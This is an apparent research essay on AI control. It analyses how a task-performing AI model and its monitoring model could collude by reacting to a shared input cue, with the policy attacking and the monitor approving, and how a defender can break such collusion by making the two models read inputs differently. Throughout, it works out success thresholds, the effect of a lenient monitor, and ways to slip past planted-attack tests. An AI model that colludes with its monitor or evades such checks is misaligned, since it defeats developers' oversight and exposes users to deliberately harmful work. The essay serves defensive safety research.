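# Breaking input-triggered collusion between an AI model and its monitor by making them read the trigger differently

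## Collusion triggered by features of the input

Input-keyed collusion could let two AI models cooperate against their developer without sending each other messages. One model does a task and the other checks the work. If both treat the same property of the task as a cue, the first can do something harmful whenever the cue appears and the second can let it through. A search for messages between them would find nothing. However, the scheme works only on inputs where both models judge the cue to be present, and two models do not always agree.

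The models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code, by predicting how a text continues. A developer first trains a network on a very large body of writing to produce a base model. The developer can then fine-tune the base model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on rewards for good answers. People using the model steer it with a prompt, the written instructions and material it receives before it answers. Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt doesn't change the numbers inside the network. One base model can therefore serve in many roles, and two models with quite different jobs may both come from it.

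The policy is the model that does the task, such as writing software. The monitor receives the task and the policy's work, and flags whatever looks harmful for a person to examine. An attack is harmful work that the policy produces on purpose, such as code with a deliberate flaw. A useful monitor flags a large share of attacks (its detection rate, d) and a small share of harmless work (its false-alarm rate, f).

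A weak model looks like the safest monitor because it is barely capable of scheming, but it may not understand what a much stronger model has written. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed using "comparable AI capabilities" to guard against harmful planning by advanced AI, by monitoring plans and actions and warning of problems. A developer who does this has the same doubts about the monitor as about the policy, since no accepted test can establish that a capable model has no harmful aims. The developer trusts neither model and relies on the two not colluding. Often they will also share a base model, because the developer's strongest model is the natural candidate for both jobs.

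### Four cases, one of them a success

Let F be the cue, which can be any property that an input may have or lack. A model's reading is its yes-or-no judgement of whether an input has F. The colluding policy attacks when it reads F as present and otherwise works honestly. The colluding monitor approves everything when it reads F as present and otherwise inspects properly. Neither has access to the other's reading.

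| Policy's reading of F | Monitor's reading of F | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The policy attacks and the monitor lets it through: the attack passes by collusion |
| Present | Absent | The policy attacks and the monitor inspects honestly, flagging the attack with probability d |
| Absent | Present | The policy does honest work and the monitor approves it without a real check |
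| Absent | Absent | The policy does honest work and the monitor inspects honestly, raising a false alarm with probability f |

An attack can also succeed when only the policy reads F as present. The monitor then checks the attack honestly and misses it with probability 1 − d, as it would miss some attacks from a policy acting alone. The policy risks being caught and gains nothing from collusion.

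Suppose the policy and the monitor handle 1,000 tasks and each reads F as present in 50 of them, but only 40 of those tasks are the same. The two models classify 980 of the 1,000 tasks alike, but the policy attacks 50 times, and in 10 of those attacks the monitor isn't colluding. With a detection rate of 0.9, the monitor would flag nine of those 10 on average. The relevant measure for the policy is therefore the conditional agreement, c, which is the probability that the monitor reads F as present given that the policy does. Here c is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Whether that is high enough for the policy to benefit from attacking depends on how bad discovery would be for it.

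To collude, two models must have settled on the same F and must also read each input the same way. Two shop assistants may agree to slip away early on quiet days and still get into trouble because one thinks Tuesday was quiet and the other does not. The defence discussed here targets this second requirement: a defender who cannot stop two models from settling on the same F can still try to make them read inputs differently.

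### Can models settle on a cue without talking?

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. If two players must name the same one of n equally good options, and both ignore what the options are called, the best either can guarantee is a 1/n chance of matching. If the options are the letters of the alphabet, that chance is just under 4%.

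Copies of a language model are far better than people at matching each other's choices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and a group of people to name an item, such as a letter or a city. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another subject, and some earned it for differing. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did under all three instructions.

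Much of this success seems to need no clever reasoning about the partner. Even when nothing depended on agreeing, all 16 models agreed with their copies more often than people agreed with each other, and the models that agreed more in that case also tended to agree more under the other two instructions. Describing the partner as an identical copy or as "another person" changed the models' written reasoning a good deal but, on average, hardly changed their success. So two related models might arrive at the same F largely because the same things stand out to both of them. If so, hiding the monitor's identity from the policy may do little to prevent a shared convention.

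Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models and found more uneven results. They reused two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with instructions to pick an answer, to guess another person's answer, or to coordinate. In their main comparison of open models, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham set, where the focal answer often depended on cultural associations. Models coordinated substantially better when they came from the same family. Longer reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate rationales and then chose the first option in the list, but the experimenters had shuffled the list, so two runs following that rule could still give different answers.

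The same paper defines a salience function for each player, which scores how strongly each option stands out. If one player scores the first of two options far above the second and the other player does the reverse, they share no focal point. Models that differ in what they find salient may therefore fail to choose the same F, before they read any input.

A third experiment let the models see payoffs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games with 13 models, telling each model that the other players were the same model. They scored the joint results on a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and −1 is the worst outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Of the two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds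 of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Smaller open models varied widely, and several scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently.

The failure of identical models to take different roles should not reassure a defender much. They struggle because nothing tells them which is which, but a developer who appoints one model as policy and the other as monitor has already assigned the roles, so the pair only has to match. The results for teams are more encouraging for a defender. Once each player had three actions to choose from, nearly all of the 11 open models that played in teams scored below the equilibrium baseline in most games. The experimenters left the two hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so the result may not hold for stronger systems.

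None of these players had a communication channel. By contrast, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* reports a 2026 experiment in which agents could use a shared memory store. In one set of runs, four of the models coordinated in nearly every valid trial, two of them in 50 out of 50. The design ruled out coordination when there was no store. Removing the store therefore works against that kind of coordination, but it doesn't remove a cue that arrives with the task.

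These experiments are only limited evidence about monitoring. Players in the matching games were told to match, or rewarded for it, whereas a monitor is instructed to flag harm. The players also made a single choice from a familiar or visible set, whereas a colluding pair would have to find one feature among an enormous number of possible ones and then apply it across many tasks. Most importantly, a player who has settled on "Paris" only has to write it down, which involves no further judgement on which two players could differ. The 72% therefore measures agreement on a choice and is not an estimate of c. The experiments make it reasonable to assume, as a precaution, that related models could share an F, but they do not show how similarly the models would read it.

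### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

The idea of preventing collusion by making the models differ goes back to Drexler, who asked whether very capable question-answering systems, each untrustworthy by itself, could safely check one another. To the usual objection that they would collude, he replied that collusion depends on conditions, and that developers can arrange conditions that work against it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of the case, adds communication to his original list of five conditions. In it he recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. The right-hand column below applies his list to a policy and its monitor.

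| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | One policy and one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Two, the smallest possible number |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Both must take part |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Depends on the models; a shared base model makes them alike |
| Free communication | Narrow, limited channels | No channel needed, since both receive the task |
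| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | The developer can withhold memory and feedback |
| Common knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge of the situation | The developer can tell each model different things |

Drexler adds that the conditions that disrupt collusion require little sacrifice, because developers have ordinary reasons to want them. Several different systems produce better proposals than one. A varied set of critics finds more faults, and any one of them can foil a deception. Fixed models without memory of earlier tasks behave more consistently.

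The measures on this list help a single policy with a single monitor less than they would help Drexler's large and varied arrangements. Restricting communication works well against many forms of collusion but achieves almost nothing here. Drexler says it blocks coordination that requires new shared knowledge, and both models already learned the cue in training. He also suggests denying the systems a common clock so that they cannot time their actions together, but here the input triggers the collusion, so they don't need a clock. The defender's remaining options are diversity and extra monitors.

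Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, rejects the approach for systems much more intelligent than people. He argues that if twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to think a human designer can induce them to betray. They would not need to share goals or exchange messages, because each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. He accepts that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks what those systems could achieve before stronger ones arrive. Drexler answers that systems with limited roles can still do a great deal of design, planning and adversarial testing.

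Drexler's main reply is that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him, and ruling out the whole approach would require something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof in either direction. Drexler also argues that the premise about intelligence counts against collusion, because systems able to infer the existence of others like themselves would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, some in adversarial roles, and would recognise joint deception as risky. Another participant in the debate sides with Drexler on large, carefully designed groups and with Yudkowsky on an unconstrained pair, which is a reason to worry about a policy with only one monitor.

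For input-triggered collusion, Yudkowsky's objection mainly concerns whether the policy and monitor are willing to collude and how they choose F. Even if he is right about both, they must still classify each input the same way, and the monitor's willingness to help doesn't let it know how the policy classified an ambiguous input. The objection still has some force, because a capable policy could hold back on ambiguous inputs and attack only when it expects the monitor to agree.

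A critic of Drexler's list argued that copies of one model have no reason to betray each other if each regards the other's decision as its own, and that nobody knows how to build a model that reliably treats its copy as a stranger. The critic added that even language models that are not copies have a great deal of common knowledge, because they learn from much the same text. Drexler concedes that copies will always "collude" in the trivial sense of responding identically to identical inputs, and says that for some purposes a designer must count any number of them as one source of information. He would also test copies offline, re-running them from saved states under altered conditions to make deception riskier. But his main answer is to have a different system do the checking.

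The trivial sense matters here because the scheme requires only that the two models respond identically to identical inputs. However, a copy acting as the monitor receives a slightly different input, since it has other instructions and sees the policy's work alongside the task. Experiments would have to measure whether that difference is enough to change how the copy reads F.

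## How much agreement a policy needs before an attack pays

A policy that attacks whenever it reads F as present is betting on the monitor's reading. The monitor catches the attack only if it reads F as absent, which has probability 1 − c, and then detects the harm, which has probability d. The attack therefore succeeds with probability

s = 1 − d(1 − c).

In the earlier example, where c was 0.8 and d was 0.9, an attack would succeed 82% of the time, compared with 10% without any help from the monitor.

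Suppose that success is worth G to the policy, that getting caught costs it L, and that honest work brings neither gain nor loss. An attack then has an expected value of sG − (1 − s)L, which is positive only if s exceeds L/(G + L). Putting in the formula for s gives d(1 − c) < G/(G + L), and rearranging this gives the threshold for conditional agreement:

c > 1 − G/(d(G + L)).

With a detection rate of 0.9, the threshold rises quickly as discovery becomes more costly.

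| Cost of getting caught | Success probability needed (s) | Conditional agreement needed (c) | Mismatches the policy can afford per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = G | 0.50 | 0.44 | 55 |
| L = 9G | 0.90 | 0.89 | 11 |
| L = 99G | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

A small amount of disagreement can therefore deter a cautious policy. Lowering c from 0.95 to 0.85 would deter a policy for which the loss from discovery is nine times the gain from a successful attack. It would not deter a policy for which the two are equal, because attacking would remain worthwhile until the monitor read F differently on half of that policy's attacks.

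Disagreement also helps only if the monitor is good at finding attacks when it inspects honestly. If its detection rate d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the agreement needed to make an attack worthwhile drops from 0.89 to 0.80 when L = 9G, and from 0.44 to zero when L = G. A developer choosing a monitor therefore has to weigh low agreement (c) against high detection (d).

### Repeated attacks

If the outcomes are independent, ten attacks all pass with probability s^10. With d at 0.9, that is about 0.39 when c is 0.9 and about 0.01 when c is 0.6. A policy that attacks many times is therefore likely to get caught, even if its agreement rate makes a single attack look fairly safe.

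Whether this deters the policy depends on what it loses when the developer finds one attack. If it keeps its earlier gains, the threshold for each attack doesn't change. If the developer responds to the first flagged attack by rechecking everything the pair has handled and undoing the earlier attacks, or if the policy's plan needs all ten attacks to succeed, the condition becomes s^10 > L/(G + L), where G is the value of the whole set. For L = G, the required c rises from 0.44 to about 0.93, and for L = 9G it rises from 0.89 to about 0.99.

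Repetition gives the most protection when the tasks vary, because the monitor may read ten nearly identical inputs the same way. The independence assumption ignores this, which favours the defender. In the extreme case, the monitor reads F as present in all ten inputs or in none, and with c at 0.6 the chance that every attack passes is about 0.6 instead of 0.01.

### Why overall agreement is the wrong measure

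Conditional agreement counts only the inputs on which the policy attacks. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example reads F as present in 150 of the 1,000 tasks instead of 50, including all 50 in which the policy attacks. The two models now classify 900 tasks alike, down from 980, but c has risen from 0.8 to 1 and every attack passes. On the other 100 tasks, the monitor approves honest work without a real check, which does not hurt the policy.

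A defender needs c, because a measure that treats both kinds of mismatch equally would be misleading here. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) measures how closely a person's information can pick out an event by adding the cases it wrongly includes to those it wrongly leaves out, then dividing by the size of the event. Here the event is the policy's 50 attack inputs. The lenient monitor's 150 tasks include all 50 attack inputs and 100 others, so the error is twice the size of the event. By this measure the monitor can hardly pick out the attack inputs, even though it approves every attack. The measure does suit its original purpose of limiting how far two people's probability estimates can differ.

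Leniency hurts the colluding pair when developers test the monitor by planting known attacks among ordinary tasks. If the monitor reads F as present in a share m of all tasks, and the developers place their attacks without regard to F, it catches a share d(1 − m) of them. With d at 0.9, a monitor that reads F in 50 tasks catches 85.5% of planted attacks, and one that reads it in 150 catches 76.5%. A monitor that read F as present in every task would have a c of 1, but it would catch no planted attacks and the developers would replace it.

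Such tests limit the monitor's leniency. If the developer rejects any monitor that catches less than 80% of planted attacks, m can't exceed about 0.11 when d is 0.9. This also limits c for a policy that attacks often, because c can't exceed m divided by the share of tasks on which the policy attacks. If the policy attacks on 20% of tasks, c can be at most about 0.56. If it attacks on only 5%, c can still be 1, so planted attacks do little to prevent collusion on a rare trigger. Planted attacks also work only if the monitor can't distinguish them from real ones.

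### What each model expects of the other

The policy cannot observe c, so it has to act on an estimate. If L = 9G and the true c is 0.95, attacking would pay, but a policy that estimates c at 0.8 will not attack. A defender can therefore try to make the policy uncertain about the monitor, for example by drawing the monitor at random from several models.

The monitor's leniency may also depend on what it expects the policy to do. Approving honest work does the monitor no harm, but approving a planted attack could lead the developer to retrain or replace it. Suppose that testers plant an attack in one of every 100 tasks and that the monitor, after reading F as present, expects the policy to attack with probability 0.8. It would then expect about 79 real attacks and one planted attack in every 100 such tasks. Leniency would stop being worthwhile only if the monitor lost about 79 times as much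 by failing a test as it gained by letting a real attack through. The monitor may therefore need very little confidence that the policy will attack, even if the policy needs to be very confident that the monitor will let the attack through.

When both sides do need confidence, a small doubt can prevent cooperation altogether. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who want to coordinate when only one knows which of two situations they are in. They exchange messages that occasionally go missing. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) presents the same problem with two generals, who win only if the enemy is unprepared and both generals attack.

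One general knows whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, she sends a message to her partner, he sends a confirmation, she confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost. Each general gains 1 from victory, loses M by attacking in vain, and gets 0 by staying put. When the enemy is unprepared, a general should attack only if the other will attack with probability at least M/(M + 1). This is the policy's threshold, L/(G + L), with G = 1 and L = M.

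Let M be 9, so each general needs to be 90% confident. Suppose one message in 100 goes missing and the enemy is prepared one time in 20.

- If the partner hears nothing, there is an 84% chance that the enemy is prepared, so he stays put.
- If the informed general has sent her message and received no confirmation, either her message went missing (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (probability 0.0099). It is slightly more likely than not that her partner heard nothing and will stay put. She stays put too.
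- If the partner has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, he faces the same calculation. Probably his confirmation went missing, in which case she is staying put, so he does as well.

The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Even if both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, know that the other knows it, and so on for a hundred steps, neither attacks. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic message timing and to more than two players.

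The generals would do better with fewer messages. If they agree in advance on a single message with no confirmation, the informed general is 99% sure that it arrived, which is enough for her to attack, and her partner attacks if he receives it. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, also find an equilibrium with one message when messages are voluntary and costly. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies another variant, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if the failure rate is below a limit set by the payoffs.

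The mediator version is closest to input-keyed collusion, because the policy and monitor both receive the same task and each acts without confirmation from the other. Slightly different readings are therefore not enough on their own to make collusion collapse, so the electronic mail game gives a defender less reassurance than it first seems to.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced common p-belief, which explains why one message can work better than many. A person p-believes a claim if they give it a probability of at least p. The claim is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

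This can be checked without going through an endless list. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens, and a p-evident event is common p-belief whenever it happens. For two models that each have only a yes-or-no reading, the event "both read F as present" is p-evident if c and the reverse agreement are both at least p. The reverse agreement is the probability that the policy reads F as present given that the monitor does. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) uses the same pair of conditions to define a weaker kind of common belief, in which people may ignore some of what they know.

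In the original example, each model reads F as present in 50 tasks and they share 40, so both probabilities are 0.8. On those 40 tasks, it is common 0.8-belief that both models read F as present. With the lenient monitor, c is 1, but the model reads F as present in only 50 of the 150 tasks where the monitor does, so there is only common 1/3-belief. A monitor that follows a fixed rule would still let every attack through, but one that colludes only if it assigns an attack a probability above one half would refuse.

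In the generals' problem with a single message, it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared once the message arrives, but with endless confirmations there is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because whoever sent the last message always thinks it probably went missing. Morris and Shin explain that if an outcome is a strict equilibrium under common knowledge (one in which each player would do worse by switching), it remains one under common p-belief for some p below 1. Collusion therefore doesn't require perfectly shared readings. Oyama's (2015) lecture slides let each player have a different p, which fits a cautious policy paired with a monitor that has little to lose.

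Both the models' similarity and their beliefs about it matter. *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* argues that, for strategic purposes, how similar players' information is should depend on their common belief about that similarity. Two models that read F almost identically but are unaware of it may be unable to exploit the similarity.

### When the models know how sure they are

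A model may detect how strongly an input shows F, not just whether it does, and so may be able to identify borderline inputs. Suppose the policy gives each input a score from 1 to 10, with every score equally common, and the monitor's score is equally likely to be the same or one lower. Each model treats F as present when its own score is 5 or more.

They then disagree only when the policy's score is 5 and the monitor's is 4, which happens in one in 12 of the policy's attacks, so c is about 0.92. If L = 9G and d = 0.9, attacking at every score of 5 or more pays on average. However, when the policy's score is exactly 5, the monitor has only a 50% chance of agreeing, so the policy does better to attack only at 6 or above.

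Suppose first that the monitor is lenient only when the chance of an attack is above 50%. When the monitor's score is 5, the policy's score is equally likely to be 5 or 6, and the policy attacks only at 6. The chance of an attack is therefore exactly 50%, so the monitor stops being lenient at 5. The policy then has only a 50% chance of agreement at 6, so it moves its cut-off to 7. Both keep raising their cut-offs in this way until they reach the top of the scale, and no attack ever happens.

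Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, give a more general example in which two people each see a number on a circular scale with a small error. With no error, any event is common p-belief whenever it is true. If the error is nonzero but small enough, and p is above one half, an event that excludes even a short stretch of the scale is never common p-belief. A defender might hope to exploit this by making models read a graded feature slightly differently, since even a tiny difference would seem to be enough to prevent common p-belief.

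This hope depends on the monitor being cautious. In the earlier calculation, with one planted attack per 100 tasks, the monitor's loss from failing a test would have to be about 50 times its gain from a real attack before it required even a 50% chance of one. A monitor with less at stake keeps its cut-off at 5. The policy still attacks only at scores of 6 or higher, where the monitor's score is always at least 5, so every attack passes. The policy's caution has raised c from 0.92 to 1. The defender is therefore worse off against a calculating policy and a habitually lenient monitor than against two calculating models.

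Two models that follow rules can also collude without working through these layers of belief. Morris and Shin distinguish agents that choose in their own interest at each step from agents that reliably carry out a plan, and conclude that the second kind needs only information that is usually accurate. Training could give a policy and monitor such a shared habit, and the matching experiments by Ballestero and colleagues pointed more to habit than to careful reasoning about a partner. A defender should therefore plan for rule-followers and not count on strategic reasoning to make the collusion collapse.

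More detailed information can hurt the colluders. Morris gives an example in which two people who know only the background odds have common p-belief in a very likely event. After each receives some information about the state of the world, they never have common p-belief in that event for any p of one half or more. Models that could commit to ignoring their own confidence would avoid the retreat, but they would mismatch more often on borderline inputs.

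Graded responses are harder to coordinate than yes-or-no ones. In another example from Morris and Shin, the two generals choose where to meet along a street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end in wet weather, but above all they want to choose the same spot. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is occasionally wrong. Each hedges by moving slightly towards where the other would go after a wrong forecast, and the only stable plan is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. By analogy, colluding models that tried to scale the size of an attack to the strength of F might fail at an error rate where a yes-or-no rule would still work.

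### Policies that are not deterred

The threshold on c protects a developer only if the policy loses enough by getting caught. If it loses nothing, L is zero and every attack with some chance of success is worth attempting. With d at 0.9, the required agreement reaches zero when L falls to one ninth of G. Below that, the policy would attack even if the monitor were entirely honest, so making the two models disagree about F would not deter it.

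The same can happen if the policy loses something by working honestly. A policy that expects the developer to retrain it soon may have little reason to wait. If it loses an amount W by holding back, the condition becomes s > (L − W)/(G + L). For L = 9G and W = G, the required c drops from 0.89 to 0.78. A developer cannot directly measure G, L or W for a given model, and the model may not weigh outcomes this way at all, so a calculated threshold depends on assumptions about the policy's goals.

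In the formula, d is the detection rate on inputs where the policy reads F as present and the monitor does not, which may differ from the average over ordinary tests. The formula also assumes that the person who examines a flagged attack recognises it. If that person wrongly dismisses one in five flagged attacks, the effective detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the c needed for an attack to pay when L = 9G falls to 0.86.

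A policy that needs only one success is a particular problem, because G may be enormous compared with L and the policy may try again after a failure. Against an honest monitor that catches 90% of attacks, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. If the developer shuts the policy down after the first attack the monitor catches, the chance is 10%, because the policy can't try again after a failure.

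## What two imperfect readers of the same input can agree on

How closely a policy and a monitor can agree depends partly on how common the trigger is. Suppose each model misreads 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Then c is about 0.98 if half of all inputs have F, but only 0.50 if 1% do, even though the models are equally accurate in both cases.

False positives cause the drop. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 have F. The policy detects F in 99 of these, but also wrongly detects it in 99 of the other 9,900, so half of its 198 attacks are mistakes. The monitor's errors fall mostly on other inputs, so it agrees with about 98 of the policy's correct detections but only one of the false ones. Overall agreement doesn't reveal this problem, because the two models classify 98% of inputs alike whether F is common or rare.

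| Share of inputs with F | c if each model misreads 1% | c if each model misreads 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With 1% errors and a detection rate of 0.9, a policy that loses nine times as much from discovery as it gains from success would need F to appear in at least 8% of inputs for an attack to be worthwhile. If the gain and loss are equal, 0.8% is enough. A monitor that approved everything on half of all tasks would catch only 45% of planted attacks, so a very common F would expose it in testing.

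The policy can avoid most false positives by attacking only when its confidence that F is present is very high. Suppose it then misses 30% of the inputs with F but wrongly detects F in only one of every 10,000 inputs without it. If F is on 1% of inputs and the monitor still has a 1% error rate, c rises from 0.50 to about 0.98. The policy attacks less often, but each attack is much safer for it. The rarity of F therefore protects a developer mainly against a policy that cannot distinguish its reliable readings from its unreliable ones.

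### The common part

The two models might do better by combining many details of an input. Information theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, in which two players receive slightly different copies of the same random data and try to give the same answer without communicating. The comparison with a policy and a monitor is loose but useful, because both models receive the task and differences in how they process it act like noise in the copies.

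Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much the players could agree on with no risk of error. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the idea with pictures of an aeroplane and pictures of a unicorn, where the common part is the blue sky behind both.

In general, a two-column diagram shows the common part. One column lists everything the first player might see, the other lists everything the second might see, and a line joins two entries whenever they can occur together. If the players' answers always match, all entries connected by a chain of lines must get the same answer. The players can therefore be certain of agreeing on a yes-or-no question, without always giving the same answer to it, only if the diagram has at least two separate pieces. Anything they agree on with certainty depends only on which piece they are in.

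A little noise on every detail is enough to connect the whole diagram. Suppose the data are a string of bits, and each bit in the second copy has a 1% chance of differing from the first. Any string can then turn into any other, so there is no common part, although each bit still carries about 0.92 bits of information about its counterpart. *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (Beigi, Etesami and Gohari, 2014) gives an example with two coins. One player sees which coin was tossed and how it landed. The other always sees how it landed but sees which coin it was only 99% of the time. The common part is only how the coin landed.

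The common part of a policy and a monitor is the set of inputs that both classify identically with certainty. A common part would help the models collude, but they can often collude with less than certain agreement, since few policies require c to be exactly 1.

### Maximal correlation

Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that if there is no common part, the players cannot get as close as they like to certain agreement on a shared random bit, however much data they use. His argument uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation two numbers can have when each player computes one of them from their own data, by any rule that doesn't always give the same number. It is 0 when the players' data are independent. Yu and Tan prove that it is 1 exactly when a common part exists.

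For noisy bits, the maximal correlation is 1 minus twice the chance that a bit differs, or 0.98 when that chance is 1%. Beigi and colleagues explain that many independent pairs of observations have the same maximal correlation as a single pair. Longer strings therefore bring the players no closer to a perfectly shared bit.

This already limits c. A model's reading can be written as a number, 1 for present and 0 for absent, so the correlation between two models' readings cannot exceed the maximal correlation, ρ. If both models read F as present in a share a of inputs, it follows that

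c ≤ a + ρ(1 − a).

For a feature present on half of all inputs and ρ = 0.98, the limit is 0.99. The players reach it if each reports the first bit of their own copy. *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality* (Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues) cites an earlier proof that no other rule whose two answers are equally likely does better.

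The players agree 99% of the time when both report the same chosen bit, but pooling the bits makes agreement worse. According to a formula in O'Donnell's *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), they agree only about 94% of the time if each reports whether a very long string contains more ones than zeros. Agreement falls because noise often changes which is more common when the two counts are close.

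### Limits for rare features

When F is rare, maximal correlation alone gives too loose a limit. Suppose F requires ten particular bits to have particular values, which happens in one in 1,024 random strings. With 1% noise, the second player's copy keeps all ten values with probability 0.99^10, so c is 0.90. If F depends on 100 bits in this way, c is only 0.37.

A cleverer choice of feature could improve on this, but not by much. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, studied players who want to agree on a string of k random bits. If each bit differs with probability ε, reporting the first k bits works with probability (1 − ε)^k. They proved that no strategy can succeed with probability greater than

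2^(−kε/(1 − ε)).

With 1% noise, the limit is 0.93 for ten bits, compared with 0.90 for the simple strategy. For 100 bits it is 0.50, compared with 0.37.

Bogdanov and Mossel also found a strategy that comes close to the limit for long strings. The players agree in advance on a random set of reference strings, and each reports the one nearest to their own copy. But with 1% noise, the success rate that the proof guarantees is higher than the simple strategy's only beyond about 2,400 bits, where both would work less than once in ten billion attempts.

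Agreeing on a long string is closely related to agreeing on a rare feature. In *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets*, Chan, Mossel and Neeman (2012) showed that if two players can agree on k random bits with some probability, there must be a feature with frequency at most 2^(−k) for which c is at least that probability. They also showed that when the bits are replaced with symbols from a larger alphabet, the best possible strategy gains less over the simple strategy as the alphabet grows.

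O'Donnell gives the limit for features directly. Call two strings ρ-correlated if each pair of matching bits differs with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so that ρ = 0.9 means that 5% of bits differ. For a feature with frequency a,

c ≤ a^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

This small-set bound comes from the hypercontractive inequality. *Local Optimality of Dictator Functions with Applications to Courtade–Kumar and Li–Médard Conjectures* (2024) uses a form of it for two features with frequencies α and β. The chance that the first player's string has one feature and the second player's has the other is at most α^(1/p)β^(1/q), for any p and q of at least 1 with (p − 1)(q − 1) = ρ². If both frequencies equal a, setting p = q = 1 + ρ gives a^(2/(1 + ρ)). Dividing by a, the chance that the first string has the feature, gives the limit on c. When a is 2^(−k), this matches Bogdanov and Mossel's limit for k bits.

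| Frequency of F (a) | Highest possible c at ρ = 0.98 | At ρ = 0.9 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

For a = 0.001, maximal correlation alone limits c to 0.90 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.50 at ρ = 0.5. The small-set bound lowers these limits to 0.70 and 0.10. Actual features may have a c below the limit. At ρ = 0.9, the feature that depends on ten bits has a c of 0.60, while the limit for its frequency is 0.69.

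These results look encouraging for a defender. If noise affected every detail of an input, a rare trigger would be hard to share, however well the models chose it.

### A monitor with a wider trigger

The figures in the table apply when the policy and the monitor read F as present equally often, but a lenient monitor like the one described earlier reads F as present more often than the policy does.

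O'Donnell's text also covers this case. Write the policy's frequency as exp(−s²/2) and the monitor's as exp(−t²/2), so that a larger set has a smaller value of t. As long as t is between ρs and s, dividing the bound by the policy's frequency gives

c ≤ exp(−(t − ρs)²/(2(1 − ρ²))).

Suppose the policy attacks on 0.1% of inputs and ρ is 0.9. If the monitor also reads F as present in 0.1% of inputs, c can be at most 0.70. That limit rises to 0.92 if the monitor reads F as present in 0.2% of inputs, and at about 0.37% it reaches 1 and no longer constrains c. A monitor that reads F as present that often would still catch almost as many planted attacks as an honest one.

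When the correlation is lower, a monitor must be much more lenient to reach the same limit. At ρ = 0.5, a monitor that reads F as present in 1% of inputs, ten times as many as the policy, has a limit of only 0.40. The limit doesn't reach 1 until the monitor lets through about 18% of all inputs. With a detection rate of 0.9, a monitor this lenient would catch about 74% of planted attacks, a drop that developers could reasonably hope to notice.

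There is also a limit on how far noise can lower c when both models often read F as present. Mossel and colleagues consider any two sets that each contain a third of all bit strings, even sets chosen to be as far apart as possible. If noise flips each bit of a string from the first set with probability 0.3, the result lands in the second set at least 7.7% of the time. For rare features, this minimum is close to zero.

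### Borderline inputs and certain ones

The main weakness of this defence is that the limits assume noise on every feature. Language models may read ambiguous inputs differently but clear ones identically every time. If so, the clear inputs form a common part that disagreement over the rest cannot remove.

A small change to the earlier example of ten-point scores is enough to create a common part. In that example, the monitor's score was always equal to the policy's or one lower. This links each score to the next, so the diagram is one long chain and has no common part. If the policy never gives a 5, the chain breaks in two. The monitor's score is then at least 5 whenever the policy's is 6 or more, and at most 4 whenever the policy's is 4 or less. The scores are as noisy as before, but the models can now agree perfectly about which side of the gap an input is on.

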